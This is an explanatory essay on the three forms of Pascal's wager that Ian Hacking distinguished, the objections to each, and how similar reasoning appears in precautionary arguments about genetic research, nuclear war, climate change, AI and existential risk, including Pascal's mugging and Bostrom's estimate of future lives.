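# Hacking's three forms of Pascal's wager and arguments for precaution about AI

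## The three arguments Hacking found in Pascal, 1972

Pascal's wager is an argument for living as though God exists. The French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) argued that a religious life is the better bet for someone who cannot tell whether God exists. He did not offer this as a proof of God's existence. *The Logic of Pascal's Wager* (1972), a short article by the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, separates three arguments in the wager, which most readers have taken for one, and names each after the decision rule it uses: dominance, expectation and dominating expectation.

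The distinction is also useful outside religion. A call for costly precautions against a disaster that may never come looks much like the wager, and critics of such calls, including calls for precaution about artificial intelligence (AI), often bring up Pascal. Similar reasoning appeared around the year 300, when the Christian writer Arnobius argued that believing carries no danger if the promises of religion prove empty, while disbelief risks the loss of salvation if they prove true. The philosopher James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, finds the same form in the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against a serious possible harm before anyone has shown it to be likely. But the three arguments rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

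### Pascal's notes and the decision table

Pascal left the wager among his notes for a defence of Christianity, which editors published after his death as the *Pensées*. It appears under the heading "Infinite—nothing". Hacking returned to it in *The great decision (1658?)*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Emergence of Probability*. He describes two sheets of paper covered on both sides with writing that runs in every direction and is full of erasures and corrections. Any division of such a text into arguments depends partly on the reader's interpretation.

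Pascal was writing for the libertine, a worldly freethinker convinced by neither reports of miracles nor the arguments of atheists. He tells this reader that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone must bet anyway. A person has one life and lives it either piously or not, so declining to bet amounts to betting against God. On Hacking's reading, wagering for God means acting in a way that will in time produce belief. Pascal knew that nobody can believe at will, so he advised the doubter to take holy water and have masses said.

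Hacking put this in terms of decision theory, the study of how to choose without knowing what will happen. An *act* is an option open to the chooser. A *state* is a way the world may be that the chooser does not control. Each act combined with each state has an outcome, and the outcome's *utility* is a number for how good it is for the chooser or, in moral cases, overall. A decision table has a row for each act and a column for each state. Pascal's acts are wagering for God and against God, and his states are that God exists and that God does not exist.

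The *expectation* of an act, or its expected utility, is the sum of its utilities in each possible state, each multiplied by that state's probability. Alan Hájek illustrates this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* with a fair-coin game that costs $1 to play. Heads wins $3 and tails wins nothing, so the player finishes either $2 ahead or $1 behind.

| | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) | Expectation |
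|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Do not play | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row has an expectation of (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × −1) = 1/2. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expectation, so one should play. If the prize were cut to $2, the expectation of playing would drop to zero, the same as staying out, and the rule would permit either.

### Dominance

One act *dominates* when it is at least as good as every other act in every state, and better in at least one. Pascal's first argument has this form: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing."

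| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Gain all | Life as it was |
| Wager against God | Misery | Life as it was |

If God does not exist, the two acts have equally good outcomes. If God exists, the pious person gains everything and the other gets misery, which Hacking reads as damnation. Wagering for God therefore dominates, and the argument requires no estimate of the probability that God exists.

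The argument depends mainly on the right-hand column, where there is no God and a pious life must be no worse than an impious one. Some versions make the pious life happier. Paul Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God*, gives the believer 250 units of earthly happiness and the atheist 200, on the supposition that religion comforts and unbelief brings angst. The table must also be complete, with no missing state, such as the existence of some other god, that would change the comparison. Finally, the left-hand column, where God exists, must have a probability above zero. Hájek points out that a strict atheist, who puts that probability at zero, has no reason to act on it.

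Pascal has his reader immediately object, "I may perhaps wager too much." Hacking says of the libertine, "He likes sin", a line from the 1975 book quoted in the blog essay *About the Text* (2021). If God does not exist, a libertine who turned pious gave up real pleasures for nothing and would have done better to wager against God. Dominance compares acts state by state, so a loss of even one unit in one state defeats it, however large the gain in the other. Franklin's modern version of Arnobius has the same problem. His imagined advocate of cutting carbon emissions says that the cuts carry no danger if the warnings prove empty, "even if some inconvenience", but strictly speaking that inconvenience is enough to defeat dominance.

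### Expectation

Once each act is better in one of the states, the choice depends on how likely the states are. Pascal writes that there is "an equal risk of gain and of loss", which Hacking and Hájek both take to mean that each state has a probability of one half.

Pascal starts with small prizes, using the same arithmetic as the coin game. Suppose that wagering for God stakes one life. If the prize is two lives, the gamble is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 life, the same as the player would keep by not betting, and Pascal says that one "might still wager". If the prize is three lives, the gamble is worth one and a half, and a person who must play would be imprudent to refuse it. The prize Pascal describes is an eternity of happy life, so the case for taking the bet is far stronger.

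| | God exists (probability 1/2) | God does not exist (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Eternal happiness | A pious life, its pleasures forgone |
| Wager against God | Misery | A worldly life |

The libertine's complaint that piety requires sacrifice does not defeat the argument from expectation, which weighs that sacrifice against the reward. Hájek lists an infinite reward among the argument's assumptions, but at even odds the argument does not need one, because a reward of three lives would be enough.

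The argument does depend on giving God's existence a probability of one half, which Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". Pascal seems to base it on the claim that reason can decide nothing about God's existence. Hájek doubts that ignorance justifies even odds so easily. A lottery ticket either wins or does not, but it would be absurd to conclude that each outcome has a probability of one half. Thomas Morris, a philosopher more sympathetic to Pascal, considers a person whose evidence for and against God's existence happens to balance. Such people may exist, and the argument works for them, but it doesn't work for the larger number of doubters who think God's existence less likely than not.

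### Dominating expectation

Pascal's third argument still compares expectations but does not require a particular probability. *Przeciw racjonalnej rekonstrukcji zakładu Pascala* ("Against the Rational Reconstruction of Pascal's Wager"), by Paweł Kawalec (2023), gives the fullest account of Hacking's definition. An assignment of probabilities to the states is *admissible* if the argument allows a reasonable person to hold it. An act has *dominating expectation* when its expectation is at least as high as any other act's on every admissible assignment, and higher on at least one. Two people can therefore disagree about the probabilities and still have to choose the same act.

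In the wager, Pascal admits every assignment on which God's existence has some positive probability. He speaks of "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". That excludes zero, and it also excludes infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. He then makes the reward infinite. In the usual modern table *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ stand for any finite utilities whatever:

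| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

Two rules extend ordinary arithmetic to infinity: adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by a positive number. The expectations are then

- Wager for God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁) = ∞
- Wager against God: (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃), which is finite.

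The first sum is larger whether *p* is one half or one in a billion. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, call this the swamping effect, because an infinite utility determines the expectation whatever its probability. The libertine can assign any finite value to the pleasures of sin, *f*₃, and wagering against God will still have the lower expectation. Commentators dispute whether Pascal thought damnation was infinitely bad. If he did, −∞ would replace *f*₂, but that would only lower the second sum. The argument runs into trouble if wagering against God could also bring an infinite reward, or wagering for God an infinite penalty.

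Suppose that salvation is better than misery by a finite amount, *R* units, and that piety leaves a person *c* units worse off if there is no God. If *p* is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has the higher expectation when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. Let *c* be 10. At even odds *R* need only exceed 10, but at one chance in a thousand it must exceed 9,990, and at one in a million it must be nearly ten million. No finite *R* is enough for every positive probability, which is why the argument uses an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson observe, however, that the wager's audience is finite, so someone in it holds the lowest positive probability. A finite reward large enough for that person is large enough for everyone else. William Chillingworth, an English theologian, had already argued from large finite sums in a wager he published in 1638. He wrote that nobody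 loves a penny so much as to refuse to spend it on a small hope of a hundred thousand pounds.

Each argument in Hacking's sequence therefore drops the premise that the reader was most likely to reject and adds another in its place.

| Argument | Cost of wagering if God does not exist | Probability that God exists | Reward if God exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | None | No figure needed | Better than the alternative |
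| Expectation | Any finite cost smaller than the reward | One half | Large enough to outweigh the cost |
| Dominating expectation | Any finite cost | Any positive figure | Infinite |

Kawalec reports that Hacking thought the third rule the most widely applicable, with the other two as special cases. This is easy to check when utilities are finite. The difference between two acts' expectations is the sum, over the states, of each state's probability times the difference between the acts' utilities in that state. If one act dominates, none of those utility differences is negative, so its expectation is at least as high on every assignment of probabilities, and higher on every assignment that gives some probability to a state in which the act does better. Ordinary expectation maximisation is the case in which only one assignment is admissible.

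Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, credits Hacking with a narrower definition. The act must have one outcome, with a probability above zero, that is better than every outcome of its rivals, and its other outcomes must be at least as good as the rivals' outcomes. That last condition fails for the libertine, who is worse off for being pious if God does not exist. Pasternack's table avoids the problem by giving both acts the same value in that state. On the definition that Kawalec reports, the two values do not have to be equal, and the third argument can answer the objection that defeated the first.

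In a note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hájek remarks that Pascal soon "lapses back" to assuming equal risks, although his argument has just made that assumption unnecessary.

### Hacking's verdict

Hacking says in *The great decision (1658?)* that logicians were mistaken to dismiss the wager. Of its three arguments he writes, "Each is valid," meaning that if an argument's premises are true, its conclusion must be true. Hájek has since disputed their validity. Hacking did not think that any of the three proves its conclusion, because he doubted their premises. Kawalec lists his doubts: Pascal's two states leave out every god except the Christian one, a pious life may not lead to belief or to salvation, the libertine does have something to lose, and the even odds are arbitrary. Hacking concluded that few people now would find such premises persuasive and that the wager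 is useless as a defence of religion.

Hacking admired Pascal's method. He called the wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory" because Pascal applied the arithmetic of dice and coins to a question that involved no gambling device.

Kawalec objects that Hacking's Pascal is not the historical one. Hacking took the mathematical passage from a longer text, and it closely paraphrases an argument that the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond had published in 1637. In the full text, the libertine grants the reasoning but answers that he still cannot believe. Kawalec takes Pascal's real point to be that passion and self-love, rather than a lack of arguments, stand in the way of faith. He accepts that one may still analyse the wager as a type of argument apart from its history. His objection therefore concerns what Pascal meant and doesn't rule out applying Hacking's three forms elsewhere.

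### Other names for the same arguments

Later writers have kept Hacking's division more closely than his labels. Bartha and Pasternack still use "dominance" and "dominating expectation" in the essay collection *Pascal's Wager*. Hájek follows the division except in some details, but he uses the terms "superdominance" and "generalized expectations" and adds a fourth argument.

Superdominance is stricter than dominance. It requires that the worst outcome of one act be at least as good as the best outcome of the other, and that the first act do strictly better in some state. An act that yields 3 in a good state and 1 in a bad state dominates an act that yields 2 and 0 in those states, but does not superdominate it, because 1 is less than 2. The difference matters when the choice of act can influence which state comes about. If the first act made the bad state nearly certain and the second made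 the good state nearly certain, the dominating act would be the worse choice. This cannot happen when one act superdominates the other. Pascal's first table satisfies both definitions, because life as it was is the worst outcome of wagering for God and the best outcome of wagering against God.

Hájek and Jackson's account is harder to reconcile with the 1972 scheme. In a footnote that cites Hacking, they credit Pascal with four arguments and call three of them "dominance arguments". By Hacking's definitions, only the first of his three arguments is an argument from dominance, and the other two compare expectations. Hájek and Jackson may be counting dominating expectation as a kind of dominance, with probability assignments in place of states. But they distinguish the three dominance arguments from the argument from expected utilities, which they say is what people usually mean by Pascal's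 wager. The version of the wager they then present, with an infinite reward and any positive probability, is Hacking's argument from dominating expectation.

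## Objections to each form, and early uses against dangerous research, 1978 to 2019

Hacking judged all three arguments valid and doubted only their premises. Later critics have questioned both the validity and the premises, and have focused mostly on the argument from dominating expectation, which requires a doubter to grant the least. From the 1970s, people used the same kind of argument in disputes about genetic engineering, nuclear weapons and the climate, and several of the objections to Pascal also apply there.

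### Dominance and the cost of piety

At the end of his notes, Pascal answers the libertine, who would lose something by becoming pious. He writes that a convert becomes humble, grateful and generous, gives up only "poisonous pleasures" and will "gain in this life". If that is true, the worst result of wagering for God (a better earthly life) is better than the best result of wagering against God (an ordinary one). Hájek counts this as a fourth wager in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and notes that it is valid even for someone who thinks God's existence is impossible. Whether the premise is true depends on what makes a particular person happy, so the libertine is well placed to dispute it.

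A strict atheist escapes the original dominance argument by giving God's existence a probability of zero. But an event with zero probability can still be possible. A radium atom may decay at exactly noon, for example, even though the probability is zero because noon is a single instant in a continuum. Someone could think of God's existence in the same way. Expected-value calculations would not move this person, but Hájek and Jackson, citing a 2012 paper by Hájek, hold that the dominance argument should, because it compares outcomes without weighting them by probability. The same holds for someone who assigns no probability to God's existence at all. The dominance argument withstands most of the objections to the other two forms, provided that a pious life is no worse than an impious one if God does not exist, and that the decision table includes every rival god.

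### Expectation and the even odds

Giving every possibility equal weight fails for lottery tickets, and for God the probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities. If the list is "God exists" and "God does not exist", each gets one half. If the list is the Catholic God, some other god and no god, each gets one third.

A doubter may also refuse to assign a probability. Morris used the phrase "epistemic nullity" for having no evidence either way. In that position, a doubter who assigned even a probability of one half would be claiming knowledge they lack. Without a probability, the doubter cannot calculate expectations to compare.

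Defenders of the wager do best to address it to fewer people. According to Hájek and Jackson, Michael Rota argued in 2016 that people should wager on Christianity if they think it is at least 50% likely to be true. His version doesn't rely on an infinite reward, but it leaves out everyone who thinks Christianity is less likely than that.

### Dominating expectation and many gods

The French philosopher Denis Diderot wrote of Pascal's wager in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". If any positive probability of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe, it is reason enough for every religion that promises one. James Cargile showed in 1966 how easy it is to come up with more candidates. For each real number, there could be a god who prefers contemplating that number to any other activity. A god might also punish the people Pascal expects to be saved. Let *p* be the probability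 of Pascal's God and *q* the probability of a jealous rival who damns only Christians.

| | Pascal's God (*p*) | Jealous rival (*q*) | No god (1 − *p* − *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian life | ∞ | −∞ | finite |
| Any other life | finite | finite | finite |

The expectation of a Christian life now contains ∞ − ∞, which has no value, however small *q* is.

Pascal's defenders reply that rival hypotheses about God do not deserve equal attention. Jeff Jordan dismisses the outlandish ones because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest hypothesis and so the most probable. Franklin thinks Pascal's readers, worldly Parisians of about 1660, took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka answers that they knew of Judaism, Islam and several kinds of Protestantism.

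Even if some gods are more probable than others, the expectations of wagering on them are all infinite, so Schlesinger added a tie-breaker of choosing the act with the higher probability of winning the prize. The rule is plausible, but it gives up what made the argument attractive, because the answer now depends on which god a person finds more likely. Someone who finds Catholicism more likely than Islam gets a different answer from someone with the opposite opinion, so neither choice has dominating expectation. The rule also can't help where the jealous god leaves an expectation undefined, because it applies only when the expectations are tied.

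### Zero and ranges that include it

Infinity times zero is zero by the usual convention, so a strict atheist's expectations are *f*₁ for wagering and *f*₃ for not wagering. The libertine, who would enjoy the worldly life more, has *f*₃ greater than *f*₁ and should decline. The standard reply is regularity, the principle that only impossible things should get probability zero. Giving probability zero to anything else looks dogmatic, because ordinary updating on evidence can never raise a probability from zero.

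Few doubters are that certain. In a 2000 paper, Hájek considered a milder sceptic with an imprecise probability, a range from 0 to some figure *x*. Every positive number in the range makes the expectation of wagering infinite, but zero makes it *f*₁. If *f*₃ is greater than *f*₁, zero favours unbelief while the rest of the range favours belief, so wagering no longer has dominating expectation.

Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, replied that this sceptic is as dogmatic as the atheist. The bottom of the sceptic's probability range will stay at zero whatever happens, even if a voice from above parts a sea in front of cameras. The sceptic would also refuse to pay a penny for a ticket that is worth $100 million if God exists.

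Duncan's other reply is about how to choose between acts whose expectations are ranges. Suppose lottery A pays $3,000 with a probability between 0 and 2/3, and lottery B pays $5,997 with a probability between 1/3 and 1. The expectation of A is between $0 and $2,000, and that of B is between $1,999 and $5,997. B is plainly better even though the ranges overlap by a dollar, so overlap alone doesn't leave the choice open. Duncan proposes using the rules people apply when they have no probabilities at all.

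One of these rules is to make the greatest possible regret as small as possible. It favours belief, because the unbeliever may miss an infinite expectation. Another, called maximin, is to choose the act whose lowest possible expectation is highest. Its verdict depends on the finite utilities. If God would leave unbelievers worse off than they would be in a godless world, but only finitely, maximin permits unbelief when

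*x* ≤ (*f*₃ − *f*₁) / (*f*₃ − *f*₂),

that is, when the top of the range is no higher than the cost of mistaken piety divided by the cost of punishment. If punishment costs a thousand times as much as mistaken piety, the sceptic's range must stop at 1/1,000.

The charge of dogmatism is the stronger reply, since the other reply needs an extra decision rule that a sceptic may reject. In 2018 Susanna Rinard defended the related view that if God's existence is contingent, neither necessary nor impossible, a rational range of probabilities must exclude zero. Most philosophers of religion think God's existence is not contingent. Hájek and Jackson add that the range could start at an infinitesimal instead of zero, and an infinitesimal multiplied by an infinite utility can be finite.

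### Mixed strategies

Another objection is that Pascal's conclusion does not follow even if all his premises are true. Hájek (2003) developed it in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* from earlier work by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff. It uses a mixed strategy, in which a person chooses between acts by chance. For example, someone could wager for God if a fair coin lands heads and against God if it lands tails.

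- Expectation after heads: ∞
- Expectation after tails: (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃), a finite number; call it *t*
- Expectation of tossing the coin: (1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × *t*) = ∞

Half of infinity is infinity, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has the same expectation as wagering outright. The same is true of a lottery with a million tickets, one of which sends its holder to church: (1/1,000,000 × ∞) + (999,999/1,000,000 × *t*) = ∞. Even without a coin or lottery, someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger has some probability, *q*, of ending up a believer, and (*q* × ∞) + ((1 − *q*) × *t*) is also infinite. Hájek extends this to people who practise devil worship, since their efforts to avoid belief may fail. Wagering for God then lacks dominating expectation, because its expectation is no higher than that of these alternatives on any admissible assignment.

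The problem can also affect people who reject Pascal's premises. Anyone who gives a small positive probability to his whole decision table being correct has to include its infinite values in their own expected-value calculation.

Bradley Monton replied in 2011 that the gambler who gets tails is back at the start and has the same reason to toss again. Heads will eventually come up with probability 1, so the gambler will end up wagering for God anyway. Robertson replied in 2012 that not every series of gambles has this result. A gambler could roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided one, and so on, wagering for God only when one particular face comes up. The chance that this ever happens is one half. Easwaran and Monton countered with an idealised gambler who can roll at uncountably many moments, which no actual person can do.

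Schlesinger's tie-breaker is a simpler answer, and it works better here than against the many-gods objection. The coin gives half the chance of salvation that outright wagering gives, whatever positive probability God's existence has, so people who disagree about that probability can still agree that wagering outright is best. Hájek accepts that the rule is plausible but points out that Pascal never states it. Adding the rule produces a valid argument, but not the one Pascal gave.

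Hájek's own repairs replace ∞ with a quantity that shrinks when one takes half of it. The simplest is a finite reward large enough for the least confident person in the audience. If that person's probability is *p*min, the reward *F* must satisfy

(*F* × *p*min) + (*f*₁ × (1 − *p*min)) > (*f*₂ × *p*min) + (*f*₃ × (1 − *p*min)).

If the reward is large but finite, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is no longer as good as wagering outright. Suppose a sceptic gives God one chance in a million and would lose 10 units by being pious for nothing, and salvation is 20 million units better than misery. Wagering outright then beats wagering against God by about 10 units, and tossing the coin beats it by about 5. Wagering for God only after winning a million-ticket lottery beats it by about a hundred-thousandth of a unit.

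Pascal could hardly accept the repair, since he held that nothing could improve on salvation, and any finite reward would be better with one more unit added. Hájek thinks every version faces this dilemma, because if adding to a reward cannot increase it, halving it will not reduce it either. Liz Jackson and Andrew Rogers would give up the claim that salvation is the best possible thing, because a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is obviously better than a 0.1 chance.

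That concession matters little outside theology, since a disaster need not be the worst conceivable thing to justify precaution. The difficulty is instead that someone must estimate how large the loss in a real disaster would be, whereas a theologian can stipulate a reward as large as the argument requires.

### Recombinant DNA and nuclear war

In the 1970s biologists learned to combine genetic material from different organisms, which led to a public dispute over whether this recombinant DNA research should continue. Anthony Mazzocchi, a spokesman for an American chemical workers' union, said in 1977 that if a runaway killer germ had "even the smallest possibility of occurring", people must assume it would. Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, reconstructed the case for a total ban. According to this argument, an experiment might produce a strain of bacteria against which humans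 have no defence. The probability is not zero, and the loss, perhaps of the whole species, would be so great that no research could justify the risk. This is an argument from dominating expectation, with an immense loss in place of Pascal's immense reward. It cannot be an argument from dominance, because a ban gives up real benefits if the research is harmless.

Stich called the argument a sophistry because its principle would forbid almost all science and much of ordinary life. A chemist's next compound could be an uncontainable carcinogen, and experiments in pollination could produce a weed that ruins the world's grain. Stich then compared the argument to Pascal's wager, using the example of a jealous god who damns only Christians. Similarly, a changing climate might one day threaten a famine that only rapid genetic alteration of crops could prevent, and a society that had banned the research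 would not know how to alter them.

| | The research would cause a catastrophe | Lack of the research would cause one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the research | Safe | Catastrophe | Benefits lost |
| Allow the research | Catastrophe | Safe | Benefits gained |

If a bare possibility is enough to condemn an act, both rows stand condemned.

Stich took more seriously the weaker principle that an activity should be stopped unless there is considerable assurance that its probability of disaster is very low. But this principle still leaves out the benefits, which Stich preferred to weigh against the risks. Some of the probabilities were unknown, but an epidemic would require several events in a row. Someone would have to create a dangerous bacterium, and it would have to escape, survive in nature and outcompete other microbes. Experiments could measure the chances of escape and survival.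 If these were, say, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the risk of an epidemic could be no more than 1 in 100,000. Stich proposed using the highest estimate that a responsible scientist would give for each of the other steps. If the benefits outweigh the risk on those estimates, they also outweigh it on any lower ones. This is also reasoning from dominating expectation, here in favour of research, but with finite stakes and an upper limit on the admissible probabilities.

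Nuclear war offers the clearest case of a literally infinite loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anthony Kenny suggested in 1985 that nuclear Armageddon has a utility of minus infinity. An argument for disarmament from that premise would take the form of dominating expectation and face the mixed-strategy problem with the sign reversed. Deterrence and disarmament both leave some chance of nuclear war, so each has an expectation of −∞, and comparing their expectations gives no reason to prefer either.

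### The precautionary principle

Meanwhile, governments and campaigners had begun to write precaution into general rules. The Rio Declaration of 1992 stated that lack of full certainty about serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A conference at Wingspread in 1998 went further and called for precaution against threats to health or the environment even when scientists have not fully established cause and effect.

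Neil Manson's *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), as explained in Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), identifies three parts in every version of the principle: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about what might cause it, and a remedy. Manson called the version in which the damage is catastrophic and need only be possible the catastrophe principle. It has the same structure as Hacking's argument from dominating expectation, and Manson raised an objection to it that parallels the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Cuts in carbon emissions could conceivably lead to a worldwide depression, then militarist governments and then nuclear war, so the principle would also count against making the cuts.

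Some algebra shows how much damage this does. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe, *a* its probability without the precaution, *b* its probability with the precaution, and *c* the precaution's cost. The expected loss is *a* × *L* without the precaution and (*b* × *L*) + *c* with it, so the precaution is worthwhile when

(*a* − *b*) × *L* > *c*.

If catastrophe is possible, *a* is above zero. Manson's story shows that *b* is also above zero. If *L* is infinite, the expected loss is therefore infinite with or without the precaution. If *L* is finite, the case for the precaution depends on whether it lowers the probability of catastrophe and by how much, and we cannot establish either just by knowing that catastrophe is possible.

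The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that regulation in general creates risks of its own, so the strongest form of the precautionary principle forbids the steps it demands. Steve Clarke, in *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle* (2005), extended the criticism to calls for restricting research in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He argued that versions strong enough to justify the restrictions give contradictory advice, and that weaker versions do not justify them. Turner and Hartzell describe a similar dilemma. The more evidence a rule requires before anyone must act, the less useful it is under the uncertainty its supporters designed it to handle.

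### Climate disaster and the price of precaution

Some writers have embraced the resemblance to Pascal. Haller's *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* uses arguments parallel to Pascal's to recommend precaution to people who doubt the models that predict catastrophe. Rendall's *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017) defends the economist Martin Weitzman, who warned in 2009 of a small but significant chance of ten or even twenty degrees of global warming. Another economist, William Nordhaus, objected that such a disaster would require climate sensitivity, damage and government complacency all to be improbably high.

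Rendall agrees with the critics that an infinite loss would make the argument useless, since even unrestrained burning of fossil fuels might save the planet, by provoking voters to elect a Green government or benevolent aliens to step in. But the loss from ruining the planet, though enormous, is finite, so the probabilities matter. Higher emissions are much more likely than lower ones to cause permanent ruin, so *a* is greater than *b*.

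In Rendall's example, a homeowner is deciding whether to buy extra fire insurance for $200 a year. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000. The homeowner thinks the optimist is 60 per cent likely to be right and the pessimist 40 per cent, so the combined probability is (0.6 × 0.0001) + (0.4 × 0.001) = 0.00046. If the extra cover is worth $500,000 after a fire, its expected value is about $230 a year, and the homeowner should buy it despite thinking the optimist more likely to be right. If the pessimist had only a 20 per cent chance of being right, the expected value would fall to $140 and the insurance would not be worth buying. Despite Rendall's title, this is Hacking's argument from expectation, with estimated probabilities in place of Pascal's one half.

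Rendall derives from the case for insurance a general rule that forecasts of doom should take priority over forecasts of bliss. The philosopher Hans Jonas had proposed the same rule on other grounds. Rendall limits it to a few truly apocalyptic threats, such as climate change and thermonuclear war, so that it doesn't forbid everything. Climate change qualifies because its mechanism is well understood and there is good evidence that acting is safer than not acting.

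That leaves open how much to spend on precaution. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) defines the price of precaution as its direct costs, the risks it creates and the benefits it delays. For an existential risk, which Munthe takes to include even a vague possibility of ultimate harm, this price seems to have no limit. The harm is so great that one more study or safeguard always looks worth having, until the risk has absorbed every resource, like a black hole. Munthe sees this as Pascal's reasoning, which in Hacking's terms is the argument from dominating expectation. Advocates of work on existential risk must say where the spending should stop, or explain why the same reasoning does not also lead them to attend mass as insurance against hell.

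Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on existential risk, had answered an earlier version of the challenge in 2016. He argued that Pascal's wager fails because there are many possible gods, that the evidence for religious doctrines is far weaker than the evidence for the risks in question, and that advocates ask only for moderate efforts. Munthe replies that we can imagine as many catastrophes as gods, and that any cut-off for weak evidence is arbitrary until someone justifies it. Munthe also doubts that advocates who call existential risk a global priority are asking only for moderate efforts, and sees nothing in their reasoning that supports moderation.

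The appeal to evidence is Häggström's best reply. Munthe is right that it needs a justification, but an argument from expectation can supply part of one. Evidence that a safeguard lowers the probability of catastrophe lets us assign a value to *a* − *b*, and spending should stop when the next safeguard would reduce the expected loss by less than its cost. If *L* is large enough, that point may still lie beyond any real budget. Munthe considers two other ways to set a limit. One is to let the presence of a good enough option determine how much precaution the riskier options require. The other, which Munthe finds slightly more promising, is to let practical considerations restrict how far anyone applies the ideal theory.

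## AI arguments from immense or infinite stakes, 2007 to 2022

### Pascal's mugging

An immense finite loss can dominate an expected-value calculation almost as completely as an infinite one. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing that many 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger still.

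Such a wild story deserves a tiny probability. In Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and each extra binary digit halves the probability. But a very short program can produce 3↑↑↑↑3, so the number of threatened deaths can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that, while a person would dismiss the mugger, an AI that reasoned this way might let a tiny probability of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths override everything else, including the fate of the Earth, and he had no satisfactory solution.

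Yudkowsky thought the original wager easier to dismiss than the mugging, because one can argue that the infinite utilities offered by rival gods cancel out. Finite utilities cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. One commenter objected that paying the mugger might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If so, the deaths are slightly less likely if one pays, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, that slight difference is enough to favor paying.

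The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a reward instead. Pascal values the 10 livres in his wallet at one happy day of life, or 1 Util. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then works out what to promise:

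- 10 quadrillion happy days: (1/10 quadrillion × 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 0 Utils
- 1,000 quadrillion happy days: (1/10 quadrillion × 1,000 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 Utils

Pascal maximises expected utility and recognises no upper limit to utility, so he hands over the wallet. The mugger assures him that no infinite values are involved, so the objection from mixed strategies does not apply.

In Hacking's terms this is an argument from expectation that the mugger can adapt to any victim. Pascal's God offers everyone the same reward, whereas the mugger first asks for a probability and then names a reward large enough to outweigh it. The doubtful step is that Pascal agrees to give promises of every size the same probability. Earlier in the dialogue he refused an offer of 20,000 livres because he doubted that the mugger had that much money. If a promise ten times as large were always at most a tenth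 as likely to come true, raising the offer would never increase its expected value.

Hájek and Jackson point out that the mugger need not ask for the wallet. Any stranger might have such powers, so by the same calculation Pascal might have to keep giving wallets away. They also cite a reply by Hiller and Hansen, who suppose that for every mugger there is another who would give a similar reward for refusing. This is the many-gods objection with finite rewards, and it works only if the two muggers are about equally likely.

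### The value of 10⁵² future lives

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* based its stakes on an estimate of humanity's future instead of on magic. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of that future. Bostrom estimated that a technologically mature civilisation could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives, then supposed that this figure had only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would still be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives" (quoted in Tarsney 2019, *Exceeding Expectations*).

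The multiplication gives a larger figure:

- Expected future lives: 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰
- Reduction in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
- Expected lives saved: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

A hundred billion times a billion is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰, so Bostrom's sentence understates his own result by a factor of ten billion. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the same discrepancy in a thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*. The error doesn't change the conclusion, which shows how little the exact numbers matter when the stakes are this large.

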